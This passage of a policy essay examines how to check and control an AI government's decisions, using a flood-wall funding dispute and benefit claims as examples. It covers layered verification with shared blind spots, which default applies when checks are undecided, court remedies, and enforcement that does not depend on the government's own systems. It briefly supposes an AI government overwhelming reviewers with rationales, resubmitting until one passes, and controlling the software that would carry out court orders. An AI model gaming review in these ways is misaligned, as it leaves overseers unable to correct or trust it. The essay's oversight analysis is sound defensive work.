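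Benefit claims would need a lighter version. Critics would read every file, auditors would examine disputed files and a few hundred others chosen at random, and juries would only set general standards, such as the maximum acceptable error rate.

### When more layers help

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the usual argument for layered protection as a formula. If each layer *i* misses a problem with probability *mᵢ*, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the layers must fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

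*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ × …

If each of four layers misses one bad rationale in five, all four miss 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that one bad rationale in ten falls in a blind spot that all four layers share. All four pass those rationales, so the combined miss rate is about 10%, roughly sixty times what it would be if the layers' misses were independent. Each layer could still miss one bad rationale in five overall, so testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

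A fifth layer with the same blind spot would leave the rate at about 10%, even if it caught everything else. A much worse layer that missed half of all bad rationales would cut the rate to about 5% if its misses were independent of the others'. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) similarly conclude that an AI safety method that fails in unusual conditions can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure how often the methods would fail together.

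Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that any one layer can stop a bad rationale. The flood procedure could easily violate this assumption. If auditors examined only the points that critics raised, and jurors considered only what the auditors confirmed, a bad rationale would be stopped only if all three stages caught the flaw. If each stage had an 80% chance of catching it, the procedure would stop 51% of bad rationales, compared with 80% for one layer working alone.

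Auditors should therefore list their own doubts before they read the critics' objections, and jurors should be able to demand a check that nobody has proposed. But giving every layer a veto would block too many sound rationales, because false objections add up across layers as they do across critics. If each of four independent layers wrongly rejected 5% of sound rationales, 18.5% of them would fail. A reasonable compromise is to let any layer force a further inquiry but let only the jury refuse the rationale. The jury could still overlook a proven flaw and let a bad decision through, but the later draw gives some chance of finding it.

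### What the layers may share

Separate teams may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents using 23 models, and also found that the programs' failures overlapped substantially.

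Auditors, critics, jurors and spot-checkers differ more than those programs did. They could still depend on the same things without anyone noticing:

- **The model supplier.** The critics, the auditors' search tool and the software that summarises the jury's discussion could all run on one company's model. The AI reviewers in Waites's system, for example, all came from the same model family.
- **The data.** Everyone may be using water levels from the same misplaced gauge.
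- **The budget.** If one ministry pays for the auditors, the juries and the reviewers, a single cut weakens all of them, and nobody has to interfere with a verdict.
- **The source of explanations.** All four may start from the government's own summary of the evidence. Niu uses the term "routing capture" for the power that comes from controlling which documents reach a decision-maker. The proposed remedy is a log of the documents a system found but left out, with a standard reason for each omission.
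- **The list of known errors.** If the inspectorate tests every verifier with the same planted errors, it will select verifiers that are all good at catching those.

A 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, illustrates the danger of a shared list. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the flow was substantially greater than the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. More safeguards designed for that case would not have helped if each was too small.

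Verifiers could publish their suppliers, data sources, funders and briefing documents, so that anyone could look for overlaps. These disclosures would miss any overlap that a supplier did not disclose. The inspectorate could also run a mock case with an error in a shared source, such as a gauge record, and see whether any layer detects it. If none does, the four layers provide no protection against that error.

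### Defaults for undecided cases

Sometimes the auditors will report "could not verify", or a deadline will pass without a verdict. The law then needs a default, which will favor either inaction or the government's decision. Under *no action unless verified*, a decision has no effect until it passes the checks. Under *action stands unless refuted*, it takes effect and stays in force until someone shows it is wrong.

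| Decision | Who gains from "no action unless verified" | Who gains from "action stands unless refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the flood money | Carrow, which already has it | Denmouth and the government |
| Granting a new benefit | The treasury, while claimants wait | The claimant |
| Withdrawing a benefit | The person receiving it | The treasury |
| Emergency measures | Anyone who profits from delay | Whoever can declare an emergency |

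The defaults also change what a colluding government would do. If its actions stand unless refuted, it can understaff the verifiers or send them too many files instead of corrupting them. If it can't act without verification, the verifiers have a veto. They could demand favours for using it sparingly, and opponents of a decision could block it by slowing the review.

Italy recently adopted a version of the permissive default for its Court of Audit, which reviews whether certain public acts are lawful before they take effect. If the court does not rule within 30 days, the act counts as approved, and the officials responsible are protected from financial liability as though the court had examined it (Vigili del Fuoco, 2026). The law, *Legge 07 gennaio 2026 n. 1* (2026), applies this rule to public contract awards and lets the court refuse approval only in a reasoned decision. Refusing an act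 therefore takes more work than letting it pass. This may be tolerable when human ministries produce the files, but an AI government could produce thousands of long rationales in a day, and most would be approved unread.

Citizens can estimate the harm from delaying the flood wall. Suppose a three-month review always reaches the right answer. If the 2% risk is correct, the delay means about 31 more flooded homes in Denmouth on average over 50 years. If the true risk is 0.4%, the review redirects the money to Carrow and spares about 203 homes over the same period. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than about a 13% chance that the rationale is wrong. Less reliable verifiers would raise that threshold, and the value of keeping a promise would lower it. For a decision this large and hard to reverse, "no action unless verified" seems the better default.

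The same rule would be cruel for ordinary benefit claims. If 200,000 people applied each year and reviewers could examine only 20,000 claims, 180,000 people would be left waiting. But the opposite rule leaves claimants to challenge decisions themselves, and they are often the people least able to do so. If the government wrongly refuses 5,000 claims and one in ten of those claimants appeals, 4,500 people go without money they are owed, even if every appeal succeeds.

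Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, shows how much harm this can cause. According to Niu, the scheme treated its debts as correct unless recipients proved otherwise, which made it practically impossible for many poor people to contest them. The harm continued until it was large enough to prompt a royal commission.

A lack of successful challenges is also poor evidence that decisions are sound. Niu studied data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country put more of its public services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there. The sample is small, and the result could mean that these countries had fewer failures or that fewer came to light. Niu argues that outsiders who see a clean record cannot tell which explanation is correct.

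A fairer rule for benefits would depend on who suffers from a mistake. Grants could take effect at once. Withdrawals could be delayed long enough for the recipient to object, and a one-line objection would make the government prove its case. A refused applicant could object just as easily. Spot checks would still be needed to find benefits granted by mistake.

In an emergency there may be no time for these checks. Suppose the river is rising and the government wants to flood farmland within six hours to save Denmouth. It has to be able to act before it is checked, but the law can limit when it may do so and for how long. An independent gauge reading above a fixed level could trigger the emergency powers, so that the government cannot declare an emergency on its own. The powers could lapse after a week, with a full review and compensation for the farmers. They would not cover building a permanent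 wall, because it would outlast the flood and the powers.

### What courts do about inadequate reasons

Courts already have three main responses to a badly justified decision. They can send it back for better reasons (*remand*), pause it while they consider the case (*suspend*), or strip it of legal effect (*annul*).

The planned bridge between Sicily and mainland Italy is a recent case of inadequate reasons. Giustizia Insieme's *Il ponte sullo stretto* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Court of Audit declared a government committee's approval of the project unlawful. One problem was environmental. An expert commission had given a negative opinion about three protected sites, and the cabinet had set it aside by citing overriding public interest. According to L'Indipendente's *Perché la Corte dei Conti ha bocciato il ponte sullo Stretto* (2025), the judges found no adequate assessment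 of the alternatives. The government had asserted in its report that only a single-span bridge would do, in a way the judges called "extremely concise and axiomatic".

The judges could refuse the government's rationale because it stated a conclusion and left out the reasoning. They did not have to show that a better alternative existed. A verifier could refuse an AI government's rationale on the same ground, even if it could not forecast floods itself.

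Remand is a weaker remedy against an AI government than against a ministry. A ministry may need months to write new reasons, which gives it some motive to reconsider. An AI system could write a hundred new justifications in an afternoon and, as with repeated jury trials, keep submitting them until one passed. The law could allow only one resubmission and require it to include new evidence.

Annulment suits one large decision better than 200,000 small ones. For the small ones, Caputo also suggests narrower orders that correct a particular failure and leave the rest of the system running, such as forbidding the use of one faulty indicator. If a supplier claims the evidence is a trade secret, the court could show it in confidence to the challenger's experts. For persistent failures, Caputo would let courts order outside audits or changes in how the government buys its systems.

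Suspension matters most when money is about to be spent or redirected, as in a dispute over American flood protection. In April 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced the end of BRIC, a programme that helps states and towns prepare for disasters, and a group of states sued. The Oregon Department of Justice's *FEMA Disaster Mitigation Grants* records that on 5 August a court barred the government from using BRIC's money for other purposes while the case continued.

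In the final ruling, issued in December, the federal judge held that FEMA had no authority to end the programme, whatever its reasons (Stearns 2025, *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*). The judge noted that FEMA had already tried to move about $4 billion out of reach, and that only the earlier order had prevented it. Without a suspension, the states might have won the case only after the money was gone.

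### Who could enforce a verdict

The BRIC case also shows that a court can stop a government action more easily than it can compel one. FEMA returned the money to the disaster-preparation account after the August order. But in March 2026, almost three months after the final ruling, Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, found that FEMA had still not reopened the cancelled round of applications. The judge gave it 21 days to do so, and accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze explained part of the delay. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reports that FEMA reopened applications on 25 March, within that deadline. It also cites a finding by Congress's audit office that FEMA made no BRIC awards between April 2025 and March 2026.

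FEMA's staff could read the order and carry it out, but a court's order to an AI government would depend on software that the government might control. Rost argues that disclosure, hearings and sanctions fail together when overseers cannot judge performance. Even overseers who judged correctly would achieve nothing if the payments went out anyway.

The means of stopping a decision should therefore be outside the government's systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes a dedicated safety system at ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the Geneva accelerator, that can put the equipment into a safe state without relying on the system that runs the detector. For the flood money, the equivalent could be an account at an independent central bank that pays out only when both the government and the court have signed digitally. The court could then suspend the decision by withholding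 its signature.

It is harder to make an AI government pay a benefit it has wrongly refused, because withholding a signature does not produce a payment. Parliament could set aside a reserve for the court to pay successful claimants directly. Other orders, such as one to build a wall in Carrow, need engineers and contractors who will take instructions from someone other than the AI government.

A government that loses may also try to change the rules. After the ruling on the Sicilian bridge, the Italian cabinet could correct the approval or insist on it, in which case the Court of Audit would register it "with reservation". *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto* (Foà, 2026) analyses a third option, a draft decree that would give a special commissioner powers over the project and narrow the court's review. The paper's subtitle describes this as the controlled party limiting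 the powers of its controller. An AI government should not be able to amend the laws on verification, appoint the judges who apply them or set those judges' budgets. Parliament could require a large majority for any change and delay it until after the next election.

The last resort is to take decisions away from the AI system, which is a credible threat only if somebody else can make them. If a caseworker can decide 1,000 benefit claims a year, replacing a system that decides 200,000 would take 200 trained caseworkers with access to the files. A state that had dismissed all its caseworkers would have to keep using a system that had failed its checks, or stop deciding claims. To avoid this, a state could keep a smaller staff and maintain their skills by giving them a random share of real claims every month. It could also store an older version of the system that auditors had already tested.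 Both would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, so the law should protect their funding too.
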